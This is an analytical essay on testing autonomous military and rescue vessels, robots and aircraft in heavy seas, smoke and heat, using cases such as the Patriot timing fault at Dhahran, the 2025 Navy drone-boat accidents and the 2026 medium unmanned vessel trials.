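Many small, sensible decisions can remove the hard trials from a test programme. Suppose the coast guard plans 300 trials that match its real missions, with 60 of them in heavy seas. On a rough morning, the safety officer keeps the boat in harbour because the crew of the support boat would also be in danger. The manager has a deadline, so the team makes up the lost trial on the next calm day. If this happens every time, the coast guard will complete 300 trials without testing the boat in heavy seas, where the results mattered most. Bad weather also cut into the Predator's operational test.

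In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, similar to its record over the previous nine years. Reasons for the shortfalls included ranges and instruments that could not support realistic tests, test systems that differed from the ones users would receive, and early fielding without an operational test. Safety restrictions also limited some tests. DOT&E often attached conditions when it approved a test plan, and one common reason was that the plan covered too few of the environments in which troops would use the system, including arctic and tropical ones.

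Builders demonstrating a boat to buyers have another reason to choose easy conditions. They can decide where the swimmer will be and rehearse until the rescue goes well. This proves that the boat can perform a rescue, which is worth knowing early in a programme. But officials should not count the demonstration as one of their *n* trials, because the builder chose the conditions and may have shown only the best of many attempts.

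A coast guard can keep its trials from drifting toward calm seas by setting a minimum number for each condition. Its team could then postpone a heavy-sea trial but could not replace it with a calm-sea one. This would make delays more likely, since the team might have to wait weeks for the right weather. Officials should include that wait when they estimate how many people would die because testing delayed the system's use.

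### Differences between developmental and operational results

The same system can do worse in operational tests than in developmental ones just because the mix of conditions is different. Suppose engineers run 5 per cent of their developmental trials in heavy seas, while operational testers run 20 per cent, to match real use. A boat that is fragile in heavy seas would fail in 1.7 per cent of the developmental trials and 6.2 per cent of the operational ones. The gap can widen when different people run and maintain the boat. Engineers know which commands to avoid and may overhaul the boat before every trial, while an ordinary crew has a manual and the spare parts in stock.

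In the latest operational tests, from fiscal 2025, DOT&E found only three of 13 systems operationally suitable, meaning broadly that ordinary users could keep them working and use them safely. The other ten had problems with reliability, availability, safety or training. Over the previous nine years, DOT&E found 77 of 159 systems suitable, or 48 per cent.

With a sample of only thirteen, a result this bad would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time even if the long-run rate were still 48 per cent. The counts also cover only operational tests, so they don't measure how far systems fell from their developmental results. Still, most of these systems had presumably been through developmental tests, so either those tests missed the problems or managers went ahead before engineers had fixed them. The limitations DOT&E lists include a lack of operational context in developmental testing,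 which would help explain any problems those tests missed.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Testers may not realise that a result depends on a particular condition. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery protecting the air base there did not engage the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the battery stayed on.

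When a Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the software predicted where the object would be next. The radar then searched only a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it.

The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second from when the crew switched it on, then converted this count into seconds. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. The conversion therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth it counted.

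| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the range gate had moved so far that the radar could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and expected crews to move it every few hours. In the Gulf, crews generally left it in one place and used it against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. Short trials would almost certainly have missed the fault. If testers had tried 1,000 interceptions, each within an hour of switching the system on, and all had succeeded, they would have calculated an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. That bound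 would have applied to a battery in its first hour of running, but not to one that had been running for four days. A single trial after 24 hours of running would probably have revealed the fault.

The Army received a warning on 11 February, when Israeli data showed the Patriot project office that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. American commanders had decided against using data recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Project officials knew that the system lost its target at a shift of 50 per cent. Since the shift grew in proportion to time, they could have worked out that a battery would reach this point after 20 hours, but according to GAO they did not do the calculation. They assumed the Israelis were unusual in running the system for eight hours or more. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how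 long was too long. Crews could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

The project office had released corrected software on 16 February. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but technicians did not install it in the battery's computer until after the attack. GAO reports that it reached Dhahran itself on 26 February, the day after the attack.

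Real use revealed this fault, and engineers corrected it within five days of receiving the data. Someone who wants to field systems sooner could cite this as support, but 28 people died before the correction arrived. By September 1991 the project office had also run an endurance test, operating the system continuously for a long period to check for similar problems. It could have run such a test as soon as the Army planned to keep Patriots in permanent positions.

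The coast guard could make a similar mistake if it tested its boat only on two-hour trips and then used it for all-night searches. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, describes several tests that would guard against this. In one, researchers ran an obstacle-detection and navigation system in the field for several weeks. In another, an automated procedure exercised every capability of unmanned ground vehicles over long periods before customers accepted them, and found many failures.

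### What simulation adds and where it misleads

Engineers can use simulation to test situations that would be too dangerous or too rare to arrange at sea. They can repeat a scene and change only the height of the waves, or run thousands of rescues overnight. They can also search for failures deliberately. Chur and colleagues describe AmbieGen, a program that generates scenes for a robot and gradually alters them to make failures more likely. A boat builder could use a similar program to vary the spacing of the waves until the boat could no longer detect the swimmer.

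Much of the research on robot testing concerns simulation. Of the review's papers on test environments, 43 dealt with simulation and 13 with the real world. Another 41 papers, which Chur and colleagues classified separately, covered field-based testing, in which the robot works in its intended environment. These are counts of published papers, so the balance in a coast guard's own test programme may be very different.

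Simulators reproduce friction, sensor noise and the bending of materials imperfectly. Engineers call this difference the simulation-reality gap, and they cannot close it by running more simulations. After a million simulated missions without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about three in a million, but only inside the simulator. If simulated spray never blinds the camera, none of those missions has tested what happens when real spray does. Officials who added the million simulated missions to their 300 real ones would greatly overstate what they knew.

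DOT&E relies on simulation because live tests can't cover every combat scenario, but it repeatedly found models that nobody had properly checked. It rejected two testing documents in fiscal 2025 because the programmes had too few resources to check their simulations. It also warned that rival countries are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships, for example, had only two threat models validated by American intelligence agencies.

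The best check on a simulator is to run the same missions in simulation and at sea. If the simulator predicts that the boat will fail in 2 per cent of heavy-sea missions but it fails in six of 20 real ones, the simulator has left out something important. If the results agree, officials have some reason to trust the simulator's predictions for slightly rougher water, but less for a hurricane.

Failures in simulation are often more useful than successes, because a test crew can try to reproduce them with the real boat. A success may occur only because the simulator leaves out whatever would have caused a failure. According to Chur and colleagues, builders therefore commonly use simulation during development and real trials for the final check.

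### How software updates weaken earlier evidence

The boat ran one version of its software in the 300 calm trials. After an update, officials need a reason to believe the old results still apply. Engineers normally look for one through regression testing, in which they repeat earlier tests to check that a change has not introduced new faults.

How much of the old evidence still applies depends on the change. Nearly all of it should still apply if the builder alters only the colours on the control-room display. Much less may apply if the builder retrains the vision software to recognise a new type of buoy, because retraining can also change how the software responds to swimmers.

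Frequent updates can leave too little time to collect new evidence. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which governments buy military hardware over decades while its software must change within days or hours. Suppose the coast guard can run ten trials a day and the builder updates the boat's software every month. If each update made the old results worthless, the coast guard could run only about 300 trials on each version and never lower its upper bound on the failure rate much below 1 per cent. To show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, it would have to keep the software unchanged for about ten months.

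Refusing updates can also lead to deaths, since the update on its way to Dhahran would have fixed the fault. One compromise is to repeat a short test after every important change and a longer one less often. The 20-trial test in heavy seas would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching an update that made a sound boat fragile. It would usually miss an update that raised the failure rate from 2 to 5 per cent, so the coast guard would still need to watch for small changes that add up over several versions.

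Some AI systems can change without any update. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined software that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own tools and sources of information, and may remember earlier work. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that such software weakens.

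One assumption is that test results remain valid until somebody declares a change. In an invented scenario from the paper, a system tracks activity at sea across successive naval watches. It stores its own guesses alongside sensor observations, and an officer coming on duty cannot tell them apart. The stored material affects what the system does next, but the version number stays the same, so nobody has a formal reason to retest the system.

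Testers also usually assume that repeated trials are independent. When each step in a task depends on the one before, an early mistake can affect every later step. If the system remembers earlier trials, one bad memory can affect many later trials. Testers who treat those trials as independent may be more confident than the evidence allows. The coast guard would have the same problem if it counted 30 trials run on one day as 30 separate pieces of evidence.

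Richard and colleagues recommend narrower claims. A tester would say that a system is acceptable for a particular role under stated conditions, measure how much its behaviour varies between runs, and specify when the evidence expires. They also discuss keeping an unchanged copy of the tested system and giving it some of the same inputs as the fielded system. If the two begin to behave differently, the old test results may no longer apply.

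They acknowledge that they mostly inferred these problems from how the systems and test methods work, and that nobody has tested the argument empirically. The argument also concerns command software, so only some of it applies to boats. A rescue boat whose software stays fixed between updates would avoid most of these problems. If the boat instead learned from each rescue where swimmers tend to drift, the coast guard would need to repeat its trials at regular intervals, even if the builder changed nothing.

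## Testing for heavy seas

To test its boat in heavy seas, a coast guard first has to say how heavy. Sailors and weather services use a numbered scale, the sea state:

| Sea state | Description | Wave height (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Calm | up to 0.1 |
| 2 | Smooth | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 3 | Slight | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| 4 | Moderate | 1.25 to 2.5 |
| 5 | Rough | 2.5 to 4 |
| 6 | Very rough | 4 to 6 |
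| 7 | High | 6 to 9 |
| 8 to 9 | Very high to phenomenal | over 9 |

These heights are averages for the larger waves, and a single wave can be nearly twice as high. A wave's energy rises with the square of its height, so waves of 6 metres, at the top of sea state 6, carry nearly six times as much energy over the same area as waves of 2.5 metres, at the top of sea state 4.

### What waves do to an autonomous boat

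Suppose the waves are 2 metres high and 40 metres apart, and the boat's camera is 3 metres above the water. When a swimmer more than about 40 metres away is in a trough, a crest blocks the camera's view of them for a few seconds at a time.

The camera also moves with the boat. A boat that pitches 10 degrees either way every five seconds turns at up to 13 degrees a second. If its software combines each picture with a tilt reading that is 0.15 seconds old, the estimated camera angle can be off by almost 2 degrees. That matters if the software calculates distance from how far below the horizon an object appears. From 3 metres up, a swimmer 50 metres away is only 3.4 degrees below the horizon, so a 2-degree error could make the calculated distance 32 metres or 120 metres.

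Radar works at night, but it also picks up echoes from waves, which sailors call sea clutter. A swimmer's head reflects very little, so turning down the radar's sensitivity to remove the clutter may also remove the swimmer. Software can instead look for echoes that persist. For example, it might accept an object only after detecting it on three turns of the antenna in a row. If the radar detects the swimmer on 90 per cent of turns, it will do so on three given turns in a row 73 per cent of the time. If waves hide the swimmer on half the turns, that falls to 12.5 per cent.

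Engineers could require two detections instead of three, which would double the chance to 25 per cent. But if clutter appears at a given spot on one turn in ten, the change would also produce ten times as many false objects. The boat might then waste time investigating waves or swerving around them. (The arithmetic treats each turn of the antenna as independent, which real waves are not.)

Spray can block a camera's view, and dried salt can keep the lens blurred long after the spray has stopped. When the bow drops off a wave crest, the hull slams into the water, and repeated slamming loosens connectors and cracks mounts. A camera knocked slightly out of line is harder to notice than a dead one, because its pictures still look fine even though every bearing the software takes from them is wrong.

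Steering gets worse because engines and rudders take time to respond. When a wave pushes the bow to one side every five seconds, a correction that arrives two and a half seconds late pushes the bow the same way the wave is then pushing it. Waves from behind are especially dangerous because the water around the rudder moves forward with the boat. This gives the rudder less grip, and the boat can swing side-on and roll over. Slowing down reduces the slamming, but it also reduces the rudder's grip and delays the rescue.

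Human lookouts also lose sight of people in waves, and rescue services allow for this. When coast guards use the international search and rescue manual to plan a search for a person in waves of 1 to 1.5 metres, they halve the width of water that searchers can expect to cover. Above 1.5 metres they cut the width to a quarter, so a crew needs four times as long to search the same area equally well. Waves of 1.5 metres are near the bottom of sea state 4, which is classed as moderate. Cameras and software may do better or worse than a lookout, and the coast guard would have to test its own boat to find out.

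### The accidents off California in 2025

In the summer of 2025, the US Navy had two accidents off California involving the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a small, fast drone boat built by BlackSea Technologies. The reported causes were unrelated to waves.

The first accident happened in a marina on 23 June. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that a drone boat had overturned the support boat towing it out of the harbour. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, gives the fullest account. The Navy was testing rival control software from L3Harris and Anduril. As a precaution, support boats towed the GARCs out with the GARCs' engines in neutral and autonomy mode off. Operators were to switch on autonomy mode only when the boats were well out to sea.

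A GARC running the L3Harris software went into autonomy mode while it was being towed. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object. It sped away, still tied to the towboat, then alternately sped up and slowed down while swinging from one side of the towboat to the other. The towboat's captain could not take control of it. His boat capsized and threw him into the water, and the GARC turned back and sped towards the capsized boat. Another captain put his boat between them while a third crew pulled the man out. The accident took about three minutes.

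The 80-metre rule is sensible at sea, where it keeps the boat from hitting anything, but the boat cannot follow it under tow because a tow rope in a marina would be much shorter than 80 metres. The boat would keep moving away from the towboat until the rope pulled it back. That probably explains the swinging, but not why the boat then charged at the towboat, which Manson writes remains unclear.

Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock on autonomy mode. This explains how the mode could come on, but not what switched it on. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reports instead that the accidental command turned on the engine. L3Harris said the operator was not one of its employees.

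The second accident came a few weeks later. A boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a GARC ran into the stalled boat's starboard side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat from the video as a Corsair, made by the American company Saronic. The GARC hit a wave and reared up just before the impact. The wave may have made the collision worse, but neither that report nor the Reuters account carried by TRT World names it as a cause. People can also drive a GARC by remote control, and neither report states whether this one was steering itself.

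A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' systems and the autonomy software from outside companies. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

These accidents can be seen as useful test results. Nobody died, and in response to the harbour accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently, while rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. A Pentagon spokesperson called the testing "competitive and iterative". Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the Navy would need to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and could not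 do.

A programme can also move too fast. The harbour test was part of Replicator, a Pentagon effort to acquire thousands of drones by August 2025, and took place less than two months before that deadline. BlackSea was already making dozens of GARCs a month, and by August it had delivered more than 100. An engineer who finds a fault at that stage has to correct it on every boat already delivered. T. X. Hammes of the Atlantic Council said the Navy was used to taking years over a decision and was now being asked to move fast.

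The harbour accident gives the critics the better argument. Engineers found that fault while a man was at the other end of the rope, but they could have found it by sending the wrong command to a boat tied to the dock, with its propulsion disconnected and nobody nearby. Too little is public about the collision to say whether an earlier test would have prevented it. Nobody can work out a failure rate from two accidents without knowing how many trials went well.

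Trials in calm water can find serious faults. The coast guard should use them to check what happens when a safety rule is impossible to obey or conflicts with the mission. For example, a rescue boat that always stayed 80 metres from every object could never pick anyone up. Its software would need an exception for swimmers, and testers would need to check that the exception does not also apply to rocks.

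### The 2026 trials of medium vessels

In March 2026 the Navy invited companies to offer larger autonomous vessels they had already developed. It wanted a medium unmanned surface vessel that could carry as much as 25 metric tons of cargo for 2,500 nautical miles, keeping up 25 knots in sea state 4. According to Military Times' *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026), the vessel also had to run by itself day and night in moderate to rough seas and survive sea state 7.

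A vessel could meet a requirement to survive sea state 7 by stopping, closing its hatches and drifting, but it would be useless until the weather improved. The requirement for speed, distance and cargo applied only in moderate waves, up to about 2.5 metres, and much of the open ocean is rougher than that in winter. In an earlier programme that this one replaced, the Navy had "strongly desired" performance in sea state 5, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Solicitation Calls for Scalable USVs Ready for Mass Production in 18 Months*.

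Rebecca Gassler, who then led the Navy's work on robotic vessels, explained the approach in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. After years of testing prototypes such as Sea Hunter, her office had concluded that industry's technology was mature enough for the Navy to buy vessels without paying for more prototypes.

The Navy received about two dozen entries and picked seven companies for sea trials: Birdon, Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII), Leidos, PacMar Technologies, Saronic and Sea Machines. The trials tested whether each vessel could perceive its surroundings, follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and complete a long mission. On 29 September 2026 the Navy announced that it would buy ten vessels each from Galliano, HII and Saronic, at an average of $40 million per vessel, with the first deliveries due before the end of September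 2027.

Three of the losing companies, Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines, each received $15 million for completing the trials. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026) also lists Birdon among the companies that completed them. The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*, citing USNI News, says Birdon did not meet the requirements. The second account fits the payments better, since the Navy had promised $15 million to every company that succeeded and Birdon is not among those reported to have received it.

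For the long mission, each vessel had to run for about 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles after a single input from its control station. That distance is about a seventh of the required 2,500 miles, and the average speed works out at about 14 knots. At 25 knots, the full voyage would take 100 hours. A vessel that completed nine out of ten 26-hour runs would complete a 100-hour voyage only about two times in three, assuming its chance of failing in any hour stayed the same.

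Neither Military Times nor The Vanguard USA reports the sea state during the summer trials. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether any vessel met the requirement in the specified waves. The Navy may have unpublished measurements. Christopher Miller, who took over the Navy's robotic vessels after Gassler's dismissal in August, said the awards reflected a mix of "autonomy performance, design, production schedule and cost", so a winner did not necessarily have the best results at sea.

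Miller said he was relaxing some of the more demanding requirements for the next round of trials to keep more companies in the competition. The new round requires neither high speed nor refuelling at sea. Dropping the speed requirement might make the vessels safer in waves, because a slower hull slams less, but passing only at low speed does not show that a vessel can keep up with a fast ship in the same sea.

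The Navy has time to learn more before the first deliveries. It could test an early vessel at sea in winter and have the builders correct any faults on the rest. The Navy is committing money to the purchase before the evidence is complete, but it does not have to use the vessels in conditions where nobody has tested them.

In *Prototype Warfare* (2026), a Center for International Maritime Security essay in The Maritime Executive, Josh Richards argues that the Navy should give much more weight to experiments that repeatedly put a vessel alongside destroyers, supply ships and Marines. In his view, a 2,500-mile voyage shows that the vessel has endurance, while these experiments show what commanders can do with it, for instance when communications are poor, and whether the Navy asked for the right vessel.

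His proposal would help with testing in heavy seas, because a fleet cannot always wait for good weather and its vessels would meet conditions a test team might avoid. But it would also put an unproven vessel close to crewed ships in those conditions. A sensible order would be to test the vessel alone in rough water first, then with other ships in calm water, and only then with them in rough water.

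### Longer runs in rougher water

Builders have announced runs in higher waves. MarineLink's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore* reports that MARTAC, an American boat maker, said its 38-foot T38 spent eight days off California without an escort. The boat, which a Navy test range owns and operates, steered around fixed and moving objects and met waves of up to 10 feet (3 metres), in sea state 5.

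Testers can learn more about waves in these conditions than in a harbour, but the sea state averaged only 3 over the eight days, and the boat averaged just over 4 knots. The announcement does not include how many hours the boat spent in sea state 5 or how fast it was going then. Steering is also much easier when holding position at low speed than when dashing to a swimmer.

Saronic ran eight of its 24-foot Corsairs for a week in January 2026, covering a combined distance of more than 4,500 nautical miles. MarineLink's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026) reports that the company claimed "no degradation" in waves of 5 feet and more. Five feet is about 1.5 metres, near the bottom of sea state 4. Saronic also said it had found opportunities to improve the hardware and software, but did not list them. A buyer would learn more from a list of what went wrong,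 with the wave height each time, than from the total distance.

These boats are hard to compare because they differ so much in size. HII's medium vessel is 190 feet (58 metres) long, so it would span more than one of the waves in the earlier example, which were 40 metres apart. A Corsair is about 7 metres long and would climb and descend each wave. Sea state 4 can therefore be routine for the larger vessel and a severe test for the smaller one. A coast guard buying a small rescue boat should give little weight to results from a ship eight times as long, even if both run the same software.

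### The first deployment with a carrier group

On 8 October 2026 a medium unmanned vessel deployed with the carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts, bound for the Middle East. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao said no carrier group had deployed with one before. "Imagine having more guns out there," he told an audience in Washington (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*).

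The Navy would not tell Vincent which model it had sent, and a source at Leidos referred her question to the Navy. The vessels from the September awards did not exist yet, so the obvious candidates were Sea Hunter and Seahawk, two older Leidos prototypes that had joined the fleet for real missions that year. Both had taken part in a five-month deployment to the Indo-Pacific with two other unmanned vessels. If the Navy sent one of them, its crews had far more experience with that vessel than the 26-hour runs could provide.

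That experience is hard for anyone outside the Navy to judge. Without the vessel's name, they cannot match it to a trial record, and Cao gave no figures for how often it breaks down or what seas it can handle. Three weeks into the deployment, Seck wrote in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (2026) that key questions remained about how the Navy planned to use its uncrewed boats.

The Navy can reasonably accept more failures from this vessel than a coast guard could from a rescue boat. The chief of naval operations said of the new medium vessels that commanders could put them at risk without putting sailors at unnecessary risk. If one breaks down in a storm, the Navy may lose an expensive machine, but no crew will drown. This reasoning works only if the vessel keeps clear of the ships around it and nobody depends on it for protection, as a person in the water depends completely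 on a rescue boat.

### Heavy-sea trials for the rescue boat

A Corsair has carried out at least one real rescue. In the summer of 2026 it picked up the pilot and gunner of a helicopter that had come down in the Strait of Hormuz, without putting any rescuers in danger. This is the strongest kind of evidence that such boats can be useful, but it is very weak evidence that they are reliable. By the formula for failure-free trials, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. Cao also mentioned the rescue only briefly, without giving the sea state or how much of the trip the boat steered itself.

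Crewed rescue boats set a demanding standard for comparison. The US Coast Guard designed its 47-foot motor lifeboat for seas of 30 feet (9 metres), which covers sea states up to 7, and for surf of 20 feet (6 metres). If the boat capsizes, it can right itself within seconds. A coast guard that tested its autonomous boat only in sea state 4 and reported this as "heavy seas" would have no evidence of how the boat performs in much of the weather in which its crews already work.

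The 20-trial test should therefore specify the wave heights, and a buoy should measure them during each trial. The team could use a floating dummy as the swimmer and have the boat approach it with the waves ahead, behind and to the side. A boat may cope well with waves from ahead but capsize in waves from behind, so a test crew that always took the easiest approach could miss the fault.

The team should record more than success or failure. Suppose the software lost track of the dummy for an average of 2 seconds in sea state 3, 6 seconds in sea state 4 and 20 seconds in sea state 5. Even if the boat completed every rescue, officials would have good reason to worry about sea state 6. Measurements like these can reveal a weakness in far fewer trials than counting failures would, though someone must first establish how long the software can lose track of a person before the rescue is at risk.

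The test also takes longer when rough weather is rare. At four trials a day, the team needs five rough days. If one day in five is rough enough, the team will wait about 25 days on average. If the boat is sound and stays out of service during that time, about two people will die whom it would have saved. In a calm season with one rough day in 20, the wait grows to about 100 days and the deaths to about six, even though fewer missions then take place in heavy seas.

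The coast guard can shorten the wait by scheduling the trials for the rough season or moving the prototype to a rougher coast. Spreading the 20 trials over several storms takes longer, but it makes their results more independent. It also tests the boat in long waves, short, steep waves, and waves that arrive from two directions at once.

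## Testing for smoke, dust and heat

Smoke from a burning ferry can hide a swimmer until the wind changes, whereas a wave hides one for only a few seconds. A rescue boat would encounter smoke only occasionally, so most of the evidence comes from firefighting robots and aircraft, which work in it routinely.

### How smoke blocks a sensor

Smoke particles absorb some of the light that reaches them and scatter the rest. In even smoke, each metre removes the same proportion of whatever light is left:

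*share of light left = e^(−kd)*

Here *d* is the distance the light travels in metres, and *k* is higher in thicker smoke. By convention, a person can just make out a dark object when 2 per cent of its contrast with the background remains. If that happens at 10 metres, *k* is about 0.39.

Laser ranging, or lidar, measures distance by timing a pulse of light to an object and back. In the same smoke, a pulse sent to a target 10 metres away travels 20 metres in all. It keeps 2 per cent of its light on the way out and 2 per cent of that on the way back, which leaves 0.04 per cent. (This assumes that the laser's near-infrared light fades as fast as visible light, which is roughly right for fog but too pessimistic for very fine smoke.)

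If the smoke were half as thick, so that a person could see 20 metres, the same pulse would keep 2 per cent of its light, fifty times as much. A lidar can therefore work well in a trial with light smoke and fail completely when the smoke is twice as thick.

Smoke also reflects some of the pulse straight back, and the software may register this as a solid object. *Efficient Real-time Smoke Filtration with 3D LiDAR for Search and Rescue* (2023) describes standard mapping programs that mapped smoke in a tunnel as an obstacle. A robot using such a map might avoid an open passage.

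Longer wavelengths get through fine smoke better because scattering by particles much smaller than the wavelength falls with the fourth power of the wavelength. A thermal camera uses wavelengths about 11 times longer than a typical lidar's, so very fine smoke scatters them about 15,000 times less. Absorption falls more slowly as wavelength increases, and the fourth-power rule does not hold for coarse dust or fog droplets, which can be as large as the thermal wavelength.

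| Sensor | Typical wavelength | In smoke | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.0004 to 0.0007 mm | Sees about as far as a person | Needs light |
| Lidar | 0.0009 mm | Loses light in both directions and may record smoke as an obstacle | Cannot measure what its light does not reach |
| Thermal camera | 0.008 to 0.014 mm | Sees through much fine smoke, but less well through fog and coarse dust | Shows less detail and does not measure distance directly |
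| Radar | 5 mm at 60 gigahertz | Smoke has almost no effect | Gives few, noisy points and false echoes |

Thermal cameras have another problem close to a fire. *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots* (2026) notes that most thermal mapping methods record the heat of objects but not of the space between them. A robot could correctly map a cool wall and still drive into dangerous heat on the way to it.

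In smoke, radar would be the rescue boat's most reliable sensor for finding the ferry, but it can easily miss a swimmer. A thermal camera should be better at finding swimmers, since a person's head is usually warmer than the sea. The coast guard would need to test both, because a sensor that works in smoke may still miss people.

### Robots in clear air and in smoke

Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, drove a ground robot through tunnels twice in clear air and twice in dense artificial smoke. The robot made two estimates of its position, one from lidar and one from radar, each combined with motion sensors. On one route in clear air, the two estimates typically differed by 6.5 centimetres. In smoke, the lidar estimate on that route was off by about 18 kilometres. On the other route in smoke, the lidar stopped delivering scans and its position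 estimate froze.

Position errors can grow quickly enough to reach 18 kilometres inside a tunnel. When a lidar's scans no longer match one another, the software may have to rely on its motion sensors. If its estimate of vertical is off by 5 degrees, it treats part of gravity as a horizontal acceleration of about 0.86 metres per second squared. After 200 seconds, it would place the robot about 17 kilometres from its true position (½ × 0.86 × 200²).

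The researchers also built a program that switches from lidar to radar when the lidar becomes unreliable. They trained it only on clear-air data, so it detects anything unusual, such as fewer returns or a change in their brightness. It also switches if no scan arrives for 1.5 seconds. On the first smoky route it switched after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the scans stopped. Without its measurements of how the lidar points were spread out, it switched only 5 seconds before the scans stopped.

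This matters because a robot that can detect when it cannot see can stop or use another sensor. The evidence is still limited. The program never switched needlessly for long in clear air, but one of the two clear routes also supplied its training data. The researchers had no independent record of the robot's path in smoke, so the experiment does not show how accurate the radar was there.

The same group did another set of runs over an 11-metre straight and a 15-metre curve, with no fog, light fog and dense fog from a theatrical fog machine, and checked them with a tape measure. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments*, found that the lidar's map and position estimates got worse in fog, while radar kept working. The radars had a range of only 8 to 10 metres, compared with 100 metres for the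 lidar.

In clear air, the robot was less accurate with six radars than with one. Measured against the lidar's path, the error was 0.97 (presumably in metres) with one front-facing radar and 3.98 with six. The group's own method, which combined lidar and radar and tried to reject bad readings, had an error of 2.17. A buyer considering a robot with six radars and a lidar should therefore ask how well it navigates with all of them running.

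Outdoor results are similar. In *AF-RLIO* (2025), researchers drove a robot through an area with smoke generators, and the lidar-only method failed immediately. The four methods compared had position errors of 12.8, 0.67, 0.63 and 0.55 metres. The largest error was presumably the lidar-only method's, since the other three used radar. The lidar performed poorly even where smoke only partly blocked its view, and recovered gradually as the smoke cleared.

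These experiments are small. Two lidar failures in two smoky runs are compatible with any failure rate above 22 per cent, so the main reason to expect the same result elsewhere is the physics of lidar in smoke. The robots were also trying to track their own position, which is a different task from finding a casualty. Artificial fog can hide a wall as well as real smoke does, but it is cool and comes without the flames and shimmering hot air that also confuse sensors at a fire.

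### Standard tests, smoke chambers and live burns

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed standard tests for emergency robots, and the standards body ASTM publishes them. Each test isolates one ability, such as climbing ramps, crossing blocks of uneven height or reading eye charts in light and darkness, and the robot's operator repeats the task many times. Fire services can build much of the equipment from timber, so results from different cities are roughly comparable.

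These tests are useful for comparing robots and finding out which ability is weak. They are less useful for finding failures that occur only when several difficulties combine. A robot may climb a ramp in clear air and read a chart in a lit room, then fail on a smoky staircase because its camera cannot find the next step.

In a smoke chamber, testers can add smoke as the only difficulty and control how thick it is. They can measure how much light passes through a metre of smoke and repeat the run at the same thickness. Smoke that limits a person's view to 10 metres still lets 68 per cent of light through each metre, so smoke that seems thin from the reading can still block a lidar. A measured value is more useful than "light" or "dense", the words used in the tunnel papers, because another team can reproduce it.

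Heat needs separate tests. NIST has proposed four heat classes for firefighters' electronics. Equipment in the first must survive 100°C for 25 minutes, in the second 160°C for 15 minutes, and in the third 260°C for 5 minutes. The fourth covers hotter conditions for less than a minute. The American military's environmental standard, MIL-STD-810, includes a simulated desert day that peaks at 49°C under strong lamps, and separate tests with blowing dust and sand. Buyers choose which of its tests to apply, so a drone described as "tested to MIL-STD-810" may have passed the dust test without taking the heat test.

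In a live burn, crews set fire to a building or a patch of land and send the system in, exposing it to real soot, flames and moving air all at once. Hot smoke collects under the ceiling, so a robot near the floor may see much better than a drone above it. But no two burns are alike, and a robot that fails may be too badly damaged for engineers to examine. It makes sense to test in the chamber first, then use live burns to look for failures that did not appear there.

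### Trials of firefighting aircraft

Sikorsky, the American helicopter maker owned by Lockheed Martin, has been testing an autonomous Black Hawk with Rain, a company that writes software for fighting wildfires. In October 2024, Sikorsky showed the helicopter to fire services and federal agencies at its headquarters in Connecticut, according to Lockheed Martin (2024). The helicopter took off, found a small fire and dropped water on it.

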